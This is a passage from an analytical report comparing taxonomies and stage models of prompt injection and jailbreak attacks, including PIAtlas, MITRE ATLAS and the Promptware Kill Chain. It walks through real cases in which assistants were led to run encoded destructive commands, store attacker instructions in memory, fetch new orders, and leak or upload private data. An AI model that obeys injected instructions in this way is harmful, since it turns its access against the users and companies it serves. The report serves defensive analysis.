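| Repeating the request | Persuasion | Instruction manipulation |
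| Claiming that the request is for research | Impersonation and fiction | Social engineering |
| Saying that the model is in developer mode | Privilege escalation | Scenario framing |
| Splitting the request into fragments | Cognitive overload | Obfuscation |

These differences remain even when each attack can have several labels. If a user gives research as an excuse and repeats a request, the conversation is labeled as impersonation and persuasion in one scheme, and as social engineering and instruction manipulation in the other. Researchers can't compare figures from the two schemes unless they relabel the attacks or convert the labels technique by technique.

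In its summary of this work, *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* reports that the most effective pair of techniques was prefix injection, which dictates how the model's answer begins, and objective juxtaposition, which sets competing goals side by side. Doing better than other pairs isn't enough to show synergy. The attacks also targeted only one small model, and other models may have different weaknesses.

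The other result is that GPT-5's detection of jailbreaks improved from 65.9% to 78.0% when its instructions included the taxonomy. This is rare evidence that a taxonomy can be directly useful in defence. But the taxonomy also describes what jailbreaks look like, and those descriptions may have helped more than the way they are divided into categories. Giving GPT-5 the same descriptions in an unsorted list would help separate the two explanations.

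### Classifying the parts of an attack

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* takes an approach closer to the one analysts use for conventional exploits. It divides an injection into seven components by function:

- Carrier: the harmless-looking content around the instruction, such as a CV.
- Delivery vector: whether the attacker types the text directly or plants it in content that the system reads.
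- Concealment: how the attacker hides or disguises the instruction, for instance as white text on a white page.
- Context-break: the words or symbols that separate the attacker's instruction from the text before it.
- Privilege escalation: how the attacker overcomes the model's refusals (alignment bypass) or gets an agent to misuse permissions it already has (capability abuse).
- Payload: the action the attacker wants.
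- Return channel: how the results get back to the attacker.

Some components can be absent, such as the return channel in an attack that only deletes files. For EchoLeak, the attack that stole data through Copilot, separate fields help by recording both how the instructions got in and how the data got out. The carrier is the email's ordinary business text, and the return channel is the image request through a trusted Microsoft service. Unlike a label such as "indirect prompt injection", the model also covers how the attacker repeated the instructions under many different headings, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve the email whatever the user asked about.

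Component labels are based on the attacker's intention. Requests to "show the current customer" and to "pull up the active account" get the same payload label if both target the same tool and data. PIAtlas instead uses tests that a labeller can apply to the text without guessing what the attacker intended. Labels based on intention make it easier to group reworded attacks, but analysts may disagree when the text leaves the intention unclear.

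### One attack under three schemes

A 2024 attack on Claude's computer-use feature illustrates the differences. A user asked Claude to follow the set-up instructions in a PDF, which contained a destructive command. Claude rejected the command when it appeared directly but ran an encoded version. The PDF also falsely claimed that the computer was a test environment. The table gives the published labels for the first two schemes, and the last row applies the component model's definitions.

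| Scheme | Labels |
|---|---|
| PIAtlas | Obfuscation, scenario framing, instruction manipulation |
| Nine properties | Yes: needs decoding, on the user's topic, preserves the user's task. No: trusted source, split, hidden, conditional, alters lasting state, changes content only |
| Component model | Carrier: set-up instructions. Delivery: indirect. Concealment: encoding. Context-break: none needed. Privilege escalation: alignment bypass. Payload: destructive action. Return channel: none |

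All three schemes record the encoding, but otherwise they overlap little. Only PIAtlas has a specific class for the false claim about the test environment. Only the nine properties record that the attack fitted the user's task, a fit that makes it hard for a defence to distinguish the malicious step from the legitimate ones. Only the component model records that the aim was destruction.

Chang and colleagues also classified an attack that copied data from private GitHub repositories into a public one. This attack differs from the one on Claude in only one of the nine properties, because its instructions needed no decoding. Somebody reporting an incident needs to know whether the attacker wanted to steal data or destroy it, though a defender choosing a filter may not.

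Even terms that seem equivalent can refer to different things. In another attack, someone added instructions in invisible characters to a legitimate skill for Claude. Under PIAtlas's rules, invisible characters that reach the model are obfuscation. Chang and colleagues labelled the attack hidden but directly readable, because a person can understand the text once software reveals it. The label "obfuscation" doesn't show whether the text was encoded or merely invisible, so software that converts labels between the two schemes would have to examine the attack itself.

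## Can an attack be described as a sequence of stages?

The schemes in the previous section record the parts of an attack, but most don't record which parts made others possible. A stage model describes an attack as a series of steps towards a goal. An analyst who uses one asks what the attacker had achieved at each point and what they still needed.

### Lockheed Martin's kill chain

The best-known stage model comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin, whose security team faced attackers who kept coming back with slightly different tools. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term "kill chain" from US military doctrine and divided an intrusion into seven phases:

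1. Reconnaissance: the attacker chooses and researches targets, for instance by collecting addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker packs malicious code into something deliverable, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target, often as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, usually through a flaw in the software that opens the file.
5. Installation: the code installs a backdoor so that the attacker keeps access.
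6. Command and control: the backdoor contacts the attacker's server and receives orders.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do, typically stealing data.

In this model, the attacker has to complete every phase, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. Hutchins and colleagues use a table to set the phases against six kinds of response (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy). In the exploitation phase, for example, a software patch denies the attack and monitoring software on the computer may detect it. An empty cell means the defender lacks that kind of response for that phase.

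The phases also help analysts follow an attack as it changes. In March 2009 the team caught three malicious emails:

| | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Aerospace committees | Missile defence conference | Celebrities without make-up |
| Flaw exploited | Known flaw in a PDF reader | Same | Unknown flaw in PowerPoint |
| Encryption of the hidden files | First key | First key | Same method, new key |
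| Internet address of the sender | First address | Second address | Second address |
| Backdoor and control server | Same | Same | Same |

The third email looked new and exploited a flaw that Microsoft had not patched. A scheme that sorted the emails by flaw would have separated it from the others. But the attacker had reused parts from other phases, and the team blocked the email on delivery.

The defenders chose this one case themselves, and the method works only while attackers reuse parts of earlier attacks. Hutchins and colleagues argue that attackers must reuse them to keep costs down. That is probably less true of prompt injection, because rewording a prompt takes much less work than writing a new backdoor.

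### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour based, according to MITRE (2026), on real-world observations. It sorts techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's purpose at a given point. MITRE ATLAS applies the same structure to attacks on AI systems. Unlike the phases of the kill chain, the tactics do not all have to occur in every attack.

CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* lists 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in ATLAS version 2026.05, released on 27 May 2026. Including sub-techniques, there are about 170 techniques, the figure reported by EC-Council, a training organisation. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so the current numbers may be higher.

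Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI:

- AI model access: the attacker gains some level of access to the model, from sending it queries to holding its weights.
- AI attack staging: the attacker prepares the attack, for instance by training a copy of the model or building a backdoor.

ATT&CK has begun to cover AI. Version 20, which MITRE released on 13 October 2026, adds prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026).

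The case studies in ATLAS record attacks as sequences of techniques. In one, Microsoft's own testers attacked a model that decided which requests for cloud resources to approve. They queried the model until they could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it got wrong, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. ATLAS had 15 such case studies in October 2021, according to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021).

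The matrix of tactics and techniques doesn't show these paths. Its columns run roughly from reconnaissance to impact, but an entry for a technique doesn't specify what has to happen first. Microsoft's testers also used their access to the model twice, first to copy it and then to deceive it, and the matrix has a single column for both. A case study lists the steps in order, but readers still have to work out which steps depended on earlier ones, as with any ordered list.

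### Trees, graphs and flows

Attack trees and attack graphs record dependence directly. In an attack tree, the attacker's goal is at the top and each branch breaks it into smaller goals. An AND branch requires all the goals below it, while an OR branch requires only one. A tree for stealing emails through an assistant might look like this:

- The attacker obtains private emails (AND)
  - The assistant reads the attacker's instructions (OR)
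    - They arrive in an email
    - They arrive in a shared document
  - The assistant follows the instructions
  - The data leaves the company (OR)
    - The user clicks a link
    - The user's software loads an image
    - The assistant sends the data itself

The tree contains 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 routes to the goal. Blocking images removes two. Preventing the assistant from following the instructions removes all six, because every route passes through that step. The three ways out correspond to the 2024 Copilot attack, EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, so the tree shows what those attacks share and why they need different defences.

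Unlike a plain AND branch, an attack graph can record which part of an attack comes first, because its points represent what the attacker has achieved so far and its arrows represent steps from one point to the next. Routes can split, meet again or loop back, as when an attacker uses one stolen password to find another.

Attack Flow, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), gives incident descriptions this kind of structure. CTID's *Blog Posts* describe version 4 as a way to turn evidence from an incident into connected flows. For Microsoft's test, a flow could connect the queries to the copied model, the copy to the misleading inputs, and those inputs to the wrongly approved requests. The ATLAS matrix lacks these connections. An analyst still has to establish them from the evidence.

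### The Promptware Kill Chain

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, adapt the kill chain to language models. They argue that prompt injection has grown from a trick for changing a chatbot's answer into a way of delivering malware, which they call promptware. Their chain has seven stages:

| Stage | What the attacker achieves | When the stage is possible or necessary |
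|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Instructions reach the model, directly or in content it reads | Always necessary |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that its training or its developer's instructions forbid | Necessary only if the model would otherwise refuse |
| Reconnaissance | The injected prompt gets the model to reveal which files, tools and agents are available | Optional if the attacker already knows the system |
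| Persistence | The instructions survive beyond one exchange | Optional, but command and control needs it |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions to the compromised system | Possible only with persistence and a system that fetches outside content |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or users | Optional |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, moves money, runs code and so on | Limited by what the system has permission to do |

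Reconnaissance moves from first in Lockheed Martin's chain to third. An injected prompt can be used to gather information about an application after entering it, even if the attacker didn't know in advance which application it would reach.

Persistence takes two forms. A malicious calendar invitation persists only if the assistant retrieves it again, which may happen when the user asks about their appointments. An instruction in the assistant's long-term memory persists more reliably, because the system adds it to every later conversation.

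An attack on ChatGPT from October 2024, called ZombAI, shows why command and control depends on persistence. Brodt and colleagues map it as follows:

| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Initial access | ChatGPT read a web page containing the attacker's instructions |
| Privilege escalation | The instructions overrode the ones ChatGPT was supposed to follow |
| Reconnaissance | None |
| Persistence | ChatGPT stored the attacker's instructions in its long-term memory |
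| Command and control | The stored instructions made ChatGPT fetch new orders from a page the attacker could edit |
| Lateral movement | None |
| Actions on objective | ChatGPT leaked the user's data |

Because of the entry in memory, the attacker could change ChatGPT's orders without further access to the victim and didn't have to get ChatGPT to read a malicious page again each time. The label "indirect prompt injection" is correct for this attack but doesn't cover the attacker's continuing ability to change the orders.

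### Have attacks become longer?

Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The averages in the last column follow from their counts:

| Period | Total | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.67 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3.95 |

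Of the 36 attacks, 22 have four or more stages. Brodt and colleagues also give the number as 21 in their abstract and 15 in their introduction, but their list of incidents supports 22. The figure of 15 matches the count for the last period alone.

Most of the increase they describe as steady comes from the comparison with 2023, which has only three incidents. The average barely rose after 2024, and the maximum has stayed at five since March 2024, when researchers demonstrated the email worm Morris-II. Reconnaissance occurs in one of the 36 attacks, and command and control through prompts in two, so nearly all the attacks use only the other five stages.

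The sample also reflects what a few researchers chose to demonstrate. Twelve of the entries come from Johann Rehberger. Ben Nassi, who co-wrote *The Promptware Kill Chain*, also co-wrote the work behind three of the nine five-stage attacks. The list is good evidence that longer attacks are possible against real products, but weak evidence of how often criminals use them.

The counts depend on definitions too. An instruction stored in a mailbox counts as persistent because the assistant may retrieve it later, but an instruction on a web page in the 2023 attacks on Bing Chat doesn't, although a chatbot could also retrieve it again. In nine of the 17 attacks with persistence, the persistence depends entirely on later retrieval. If that didn't count, the number of attacks with four or more stages would fall from 22 to 17.

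### Multiplying the stages

If an attack needs several stages, it seems natural to multiply their success rates. Suppose an attacker needs an assistant to follow an instruction, store it in memory and later send out data, and that these stages succeed with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12.

Now suppose there is a second way to send the data out, which also works with probability 0.4, and the attacker can try both. If the two ways are independent, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The total becomes

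0.6 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.192.

Closing one of these exits brings the total back to 0.12, not to zero. A single defence therefore breaks the chain only if it covers every route through a stage. But if both exits rely on the same loophole, such as one trusted website, they work or fail together, so the second adds nothing for the attacker and closing the loophole stops both.

Dependence between stages can cause much larger errors. Suppose half of all assistants are well protected and half are poorly protected, and the stages are independent within each group:

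| Assistants | Follows | Stores | Sends | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well protected | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Poorly protected | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.504 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.255 |

The average rates are unchanged, but the attack's success rate is more than double 0.12. An attempt that gets through the first stage has probably hit a poorly protected assistant, where the later stages are easier too. With other patterns of dependence between stages, the same three averages can produce any overall success rate from 0 to 0.4.

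If testers measure each stage's success rate only on attempts that got through the earlier stages, they can multiply those rates to get the attack's overall success rate, whether or not the stages are independent. Brodt and colleagues report which stages each attack reached but no success rates, so nobody can do this calculation for their incidents.

A low overall probability of success can also be misleading if the attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 12% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 72% (1 − 0.88¹⁰).

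### Where the stages blur

One input can carry out several stages of an attack, so an input can't always be assigned to just one. In the ZombAI attack, a single web page provided initial access, overrode ChatGPT's instructions and planted the entry in its memory. Brodt and colleagues treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate stages but acknowledge that they often occur together.

ATT&CK has the same difficulty. In April 2026, it split the tactic "defense evasion" into "stealth", which covers attackers who blend in with normal activity, and "defense impairment", which covers those who disable or disrupt security tools (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) notes that some techniques belong to both, because the split is based on the attacker's intention and one action can serve two purposes.

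Attackers also skip, merge and repeat stages. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge this and call their chain "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy".

The number of stages also doesn't measure the damage. In November 2024, someone talked an AI agent called Freysa into transferring cryptocurrency worth $47,000, in an attack with only three stages. Another three-stage attack used a web page to make Claude's computer-use feature run malware. The malware then gave the attacker lasting control of the computer, but Brodt and colleagues don't count this as persistence or command and control because the attacker's control no longer went through prompts. A defender would care about that control whichever software provided it, and would need to use ATT&CK to record the rest of the attack.

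### What defenders gain

An attack with several stages gives defenders more than one chance to stop it. A filter that labels each input as malicious or harmless works mainly at initial access. If the filter misses the web page in the ZombAI attack, the system could still ask the user before it stores anything in memory. If the user refused, that would also prevent command and control, which depends on the stored instructions.

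Brodt and colleagues reviewed defences against each stage and found that most work had gone into the first two. They list seven types of defence against actions on objective, three each against command and control and lateral movement, and none against reconnaissance. The lack of defences against reconnaissance may not matter much yet, because it is rare in the incidents they studied. They also found that every defence that prevents a stage outright makes the system noticeably less useful, which is a reason to choose carefully where to put one.

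Knowing the stage of an attack also helps investigators decide where else to look. Hutchins and colleagues point out that when defenders detect an intrusion in a late phase, the earlier phases must already have succeeded. A company that finds a malicious entry in an assistant's memory should therefore look for the page or document it came from, since deleting the entry alone leaves the source in place. When defenders block an attack early, Hutchins and colleagues advise them to work out what would have happened next. A blocked message may contain a new exploit that the attacker could later deliver another way.

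Finally, a sequence of steps can be suspicious even when no single step is. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes how the security company Mandiant tested an assistant that managed a company's code. The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it a key to a GitHub account they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive code and uploaded it to that account. It had permission to copy the code, and GitHub was an approved site, so a check that looked at either action alone could have allowed it. A check that tracked the code from the company's private storage to an outside account would have been more likely to catch the theft.

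## How can a taxonomy be revised as attacks change?

Antivirus companies faced this problem long before language models existed. In the mid-2000s Bontchev, an antivirus researcher, described a user whose scanners reported the same virus under five names: Kampana, Telefonica, Telecom, Antitel and Spanish. She thought her computer had five viruses, and when she removed one and the scanners stopped reporting the other four, she concluded that they had gone into hiding.

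### What malware naming fixed

Antivirus companies often discovered the same malicious program independently, and each gave it its own name. Matching these names was difficult because two copies of the same program can look completely different from the outside. Some viruses rewrite their own code as they spread, and attackers often compress a program with one or more packing tools.

In 1991 a committee of three, including Bontchev, drew up a naming convention for the Computer Antivirus Researchers Organization (CARO). The convention groups malware into families by code similarity, because similar programs usually need similar detection and removal methods. According to Bitdefender's *Virus Naming*, a full name originally had four parts, from the family down to the minor variant. Later versions added the type of malware and the platform it runs on.

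The convention gave the industry a common format, and security companies still use variations of it. It ranks the types from worst to least bad, and a program that fits several types gets the worst one. A virus that also releases a second malicious program is therefore classified only as a virus. Like the dominant-mechanism rule for jailbreaks, this rule discards information, but the fixed ranking makes the choice easier to repeat. CARO left out the type "worm" because researchers had at least three definitions of it.

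However, the convention only determines what a valid name looks like. If one scanner calls a virus Win32/MyDoom.BQ and another calls it Win32/MyDoom.ED, both names are valid, and no rule determines which is right. When there were fewer than 10,000 known malicious programs, the committee met regularly and decided on each name. By the time Bontchev wrote, there were nearly 250,000, and often more than 5,000 new ones appeared in a month. CARO also could not make companies comply, and a company that had put a wrong name into press releases and manuals had good reason to keep it.

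Software could do part of the committee's work. For macro malware, which hides in office documents, one tool compared a new program with a reference collection and listed the ten most similar programs. An analyst usually had to examine no more than five of them. No similar tool was widely available for other malware. MITRE tried issuing shared identifiers for prominent threats, but *Malware Naming Approaches* reports that the project is no longer active.

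An attack taxonomy needs labelled examples to compare new attacks with and somebody to settle disputes. Damianakis and Psounis provide such examples by publishing their labelled templates.

### PIAtlas's rules for changing its classes

Damianakis and Psounis also set out in advance when the six classes of PIAtlas may change. A new class has to meet four conditions:

- New mechanism: it works through a mechanism that no existing class covers.
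- No existing home: it can't become a technique in an existing class without changing the mechanism it works through.
- Recurrence: it appears in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
- Distinct defence: the type of defence that targets it differs from those for the existing classes.

Two classes can be merged if models turn out to process the two relevant parts of the text in a single decision, or if every technique in one class can move to the other without changing its mechanism.

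Gradual persuasion over many turns is a good test of the rules. The attacker starts with harmless questions and slowly moves towards the forbidden request. Damianakis and Psounis don't count this as a separate class because they see it as commitment, an existing technique in which the attacker builds on what the model has already agreed to, so it fails the first two conditions. It would probably meet the other two, since surveys of jailbreaks already treat multi-turn attacks as a type, and a defence that follows the whole conversation differs from one that verifies a claim of authority.

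Besides commitment, gradual persuasion may also work because each request goes only slightly further than the last, so none stands out enough for the model to refuse. If so, the attacker is changing the request itself from turn to turn, but PIAtlas defines its classes by what an attacker can change while the request stays fixed. It also excludes delivery, which includes the structure of the turns. These definitions would rule out gradual persuasion as a class before the conditions apply, whatever the evidence.

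An experiment could help decide between the two explanations. Testers could make the same final request after a gradual build-up and after a single message that appeals to the model's earlier help. If the build-up worked much better, commitment alone would not explain the attack.

The conditions for adding a class may be too strict. The defence condition is necessary but not sufficient, so an attack that gets past every current defence still can't become a class if an analyst can describe it as a variety of persuasion, and "the reason to comply" is broad enough to cover many attacks. The recurrence condition also delays recognition of an attack that has appeared in only one serious incident.

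The delay matters less because a candidate that fails either of the first two conditions can still enter the taxonomy as a technique, at a lower level. A technique only has to be visible in the text, change the part that defines its class, act on the model rather than on a human reader or a detector, and not duplicate another technique. Strict rules for classes and looser ones for techniques suit long-term statistics, which need upper categories that rarely change.

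The classes are less suited to testing. Damianakis and Psounis suggest that red teams measure coverage by the classes they have tried, but a team that tried only one false claim of authority could then count social engineering as covered without testing gradual persuasion. Testers who use PIAtlas should therefore report techniques as well as classes.

The merging rules have a different weakness, which is that nobody has specified an experiment that would show whether a model reads two parts of a text in one decision. Damianakis and Psounis accept that it would make sense to merge social engineering with scenario framing, but they keep them separate to preserve the difference between a reason to comply and a changed situation. The rules don't merge two classes just because a new defence stops both. This keeps old records comparable, though the classes may become less useful for choosing defences.

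### Finding new categories in data

The revision rules assess candidates but don't produce them. Clustering, in which software groups similar attacks without using labels, might produce some. If the other groups matched known techniques, an unfamiliar group might be a new technique.

Damianakis and Psounis tried this on their 4,663 benchmark templates. They removed the specific requests and used a language model to turn each template into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. They instructed one version of the model to represent how a text is built instead of what it asks for. A standard algorithm then divided the templates into 33 clusters.

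They compared the clusters with the technique labels using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which measures how well a template's cluster predicts its label after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. A score of 0 means the match is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

| Way of grouping the templates | AMI with the technique labels |
|---|---|
| F2LLM model, told to represent construction | 0.514 |
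| By benchmark, with no clustering | 0.40 |
| F2LLM model, without the instruction | 0.363 |
| Qwen3 model, without the instruction | 0.261 |

Without the instruction, clustering recovered less than sorting the templates by source. Adding the instruction put clustering ahead by 0.11, but that lead fell to 0.05 when the researchers left out ASB, the largest benchmark.

The score of 0.514 also depends on knowing the number of techniques in advance, which an analyst looking for unknown techniques wouldn't. The researchers chose 33 clusters because the labels contain 33 techniques. When they used another algorithm that sets the number itself, it found only two clusters in the same embeddings, and the AMI fell to 0.093.

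The results for pairs of templates show what the clusters captured. These come from a coarser division into ten clusters:

| Pair of templates | Share in the same cluster |
|---|---|
| Same benchmark, same techniques | 98% |
| Same benchmark, different techniques | 39% |
| Different benchmarks, same techniques | 0.3% |
| Any two templates | 15% |

Within a benchmark, the clusters separate techniques fairly well. The 98% figure overstates the separation, because many of these pairs are near-copies from ASB, and one cluster of 800 templates still combines a wrapper that imitates a trusted format with one that doesn't.

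The method fails across benchmarks. Templates from different benchmarks almost never shared a cluster, even when their techniques were identical. The 15% rate for random pairs isn't quite the right comparison, because it includes pairs from the same benchmark. ASB's templates alone fill three of the ten clusters, so random pairs from different benchmarks probably share a cluster only a few percent of the time. But if the clusters followed techniques, pairs with identical techniques would share a cluster far more often than random pairs do.

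A new cluster may therefore only mean that a new author has started writing attacks, and a new technique used by three groups of attackers could appear as three unrelated clusters. This is a serious problem for PIAtlas's recurrence condition, which requires finding the same thing in three independent sources. A more promising procedure would be to cluster each source separately, have an analyst describe the technique behind each cluster, and compare the descriptions across sources.

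Automated attack tools are another source of candidates. WildTeaming (2024) collected jailbreak tactics from logged conversations between users and chatbots. AutoDAN-Turbo (2024) built a library of strategies from its own attempts, and AutoRedTeamer (2025) also drew on newly published research. These libraries store whatever helps the tool attack, so two entries may be rewordings of one technique, and one entry may combine several. Each entry is a candidate to assess under the revision rules, as is any unfamiliar jailbreak that the active monitoring system in *JailbreaksOverTime* flags.

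### How public bodies revise their lists

NIST, MITRE and OWASP revise their schemes in quite different ways.

NIST released the current edition of its taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, on 24 March 2025 and says it plans to update the report annually. A week later, it posted a corrected file that only updated the authors' affiliations and improved the descriptions of figures. The edition's page lists no successor, so the 2026 update appears to be late.

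MITRE revises ATLAS much more often. A list of updates from MITRE has entries for 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025, about one every three months, although seven months passed between two of the updates in 2024. In 2026 it moved to monthly releases. The catalogue has grown quickly, according to MITRE's own notes, Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* and EC-Council:

| ATLAS version | Tactics | Techniques and sub-techniques | Case studies |
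|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 15 | 112 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 (November 2025) | 16 | 140 | 42 |
| 2026.05 (May 2026) | 16 | about 170 | 57 |

Version 5.0.0 added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, such as planting false content in an agent's memory. Nearly all of them concern AI agents and the data they use. The version also renamed "LLM plugin compromise" as "AI agent tool invocation". The taxonomy grew partly because of the effort MITRE put in. Cunningham and Dotter report that a project with companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, so a rising number of categories is poor evidence that attackers are inventing techniques faster.

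ATLAS version 5.0.0 also introduced a maturity label. A technique is "feasible" if researchers have shown that it works, "demonstrated" if testers have used it on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. PIAtlas adds a candidate class only after it has appeared in three sources. ATLAS can add a technique early and raise its maturity later without changing the category, but users then have to sort through more entries that may never matter in practice.

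OWASP occasionally publishes a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, always with exactly ten categories. The first list came out in 2023. The 2025 edition followed on 17 November 2024, according to TrustThink's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* (2025), and OWASP dates the 2026 edition 3 August 2026. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* summarises the changes. The 2025 edition dropped model theft and added two categories, one for system prompt leakage and one for weaknesses in the databases that supply a model with documents. The 2026 edition kept all ten categories, reordered eight of them and renamed system prompt leakage "hidden context exposure".

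OWASP (2026) says it tested experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents for the latest edition. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the number as 7,714, of which 6,639 were detailed enough to use. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more freedom to act than it needs, rose to third place. But OWASP's codes include the rank, so the eight categories that moved all got new codes, even where their meaning stayed the same. A permanent code with the rank in a separate column would avoid this.

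MITRE is more careful about retired entries in ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional attacks. It distinguishes "revoked" entries, which another entry replaces, from "deprecated" ones, which have no replacement. It publishes the changes in a machine-readable format, and its *Version History* links to past versions of the whole site. Keeping retired entries can be useful later. In October 2026 MITRE restored a technique for attacking mobile phones that had last appeared in version 11, at least three years earlier.

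### Repairing a broken time series

Even with good records, a revision can make incident counts misleading. In April 2026, MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic "defense evasion" into "stealth", which kept the old identifier, TA0005, and "defense impairment", which received a new one, TA0112. According to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, a report that filters by TA0005 will still return matches, but for a narrower set of behaviour.

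Suppose a company records 100 incidents of defence evasion in the quarter before the split and 100 similar incidents in the quarter after it. In 60 of the later incidents, attackers only hid their activity, in 25 they only disabled security tools, and in 15 they did both.

| What the company counts | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents labelled TA0005 | 100 | 75 |
| Incidents labelled TA0112 | – | 40 |
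| The two counts added together | 100 | 115 |
| Incidents with at least one of the labels | 100 | 100 |

A chart of TA0005 shows a 25% fall, although attackers' behavior has not changed. Adding the two counts gives a 15% rise because it counts 15 incidents twice. Only the last row correctly shows no change.

To calculate it, the company needs an identifier for each incident, the ATT&CK version used for each label, and a mapping from TA0005 in version 18 to TA0005 and TA0112 in version 19. The software can then find every incident with either new label and count it once.

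Retiring TA0005 and issuing two new identifiers would have been safer. The old search would then have dropped from 100 to zero, which an analyst is much more likely to investigate than a believable 25% fall. But existing detection rules and reports would all have needed changes at once. Because the identifier was reused, some can keep running, but their owners may not notice that they now cover less.

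The mapping restores the combined series, but a separate history for stealth requires dividing the old incidents. If the records include techniques as well as tactics, software can divide many of them by looking up which tactic each technique now belongs to. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* describes a similar process for detection rules. The split also reorganised the technique for impairing defences, so a person would need to check some records.

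If the old records contain only the tactic, the company can estimate the division from a sample. Suppose an analyst rereads a random 40 of the 100 old incidents and finds that attackers hid their activity in 30 of them. The estimate for the whole quarter is 75 incidents, with a 95% margin of error of about 10. That is precise enough to rule out a large fall in stealth, but not a small one.

Incident counts can also stop being comparable over time if a category's meaning changes when it is renamed. OWASP's "system prompt leakage" covered the developer's instructions to a model, but its replacement, "hidden context exposure", covers anything the model can see that users are not supposed to read. The number of incidents could rise after August 2026 just because more of them qualify. A mapping between versions should therefore record whether each new category matches the old one, is wider or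 narrower, or only partly overlaps it.

When the old and new categories only partly overlap, the company can label new incidents under both versions for a few months. If 40 incidents fit the old definition and 50 fit the new one, the increase of ten comes from the change in definition, and the company can adjust for it when comparing the years before and after the revision.
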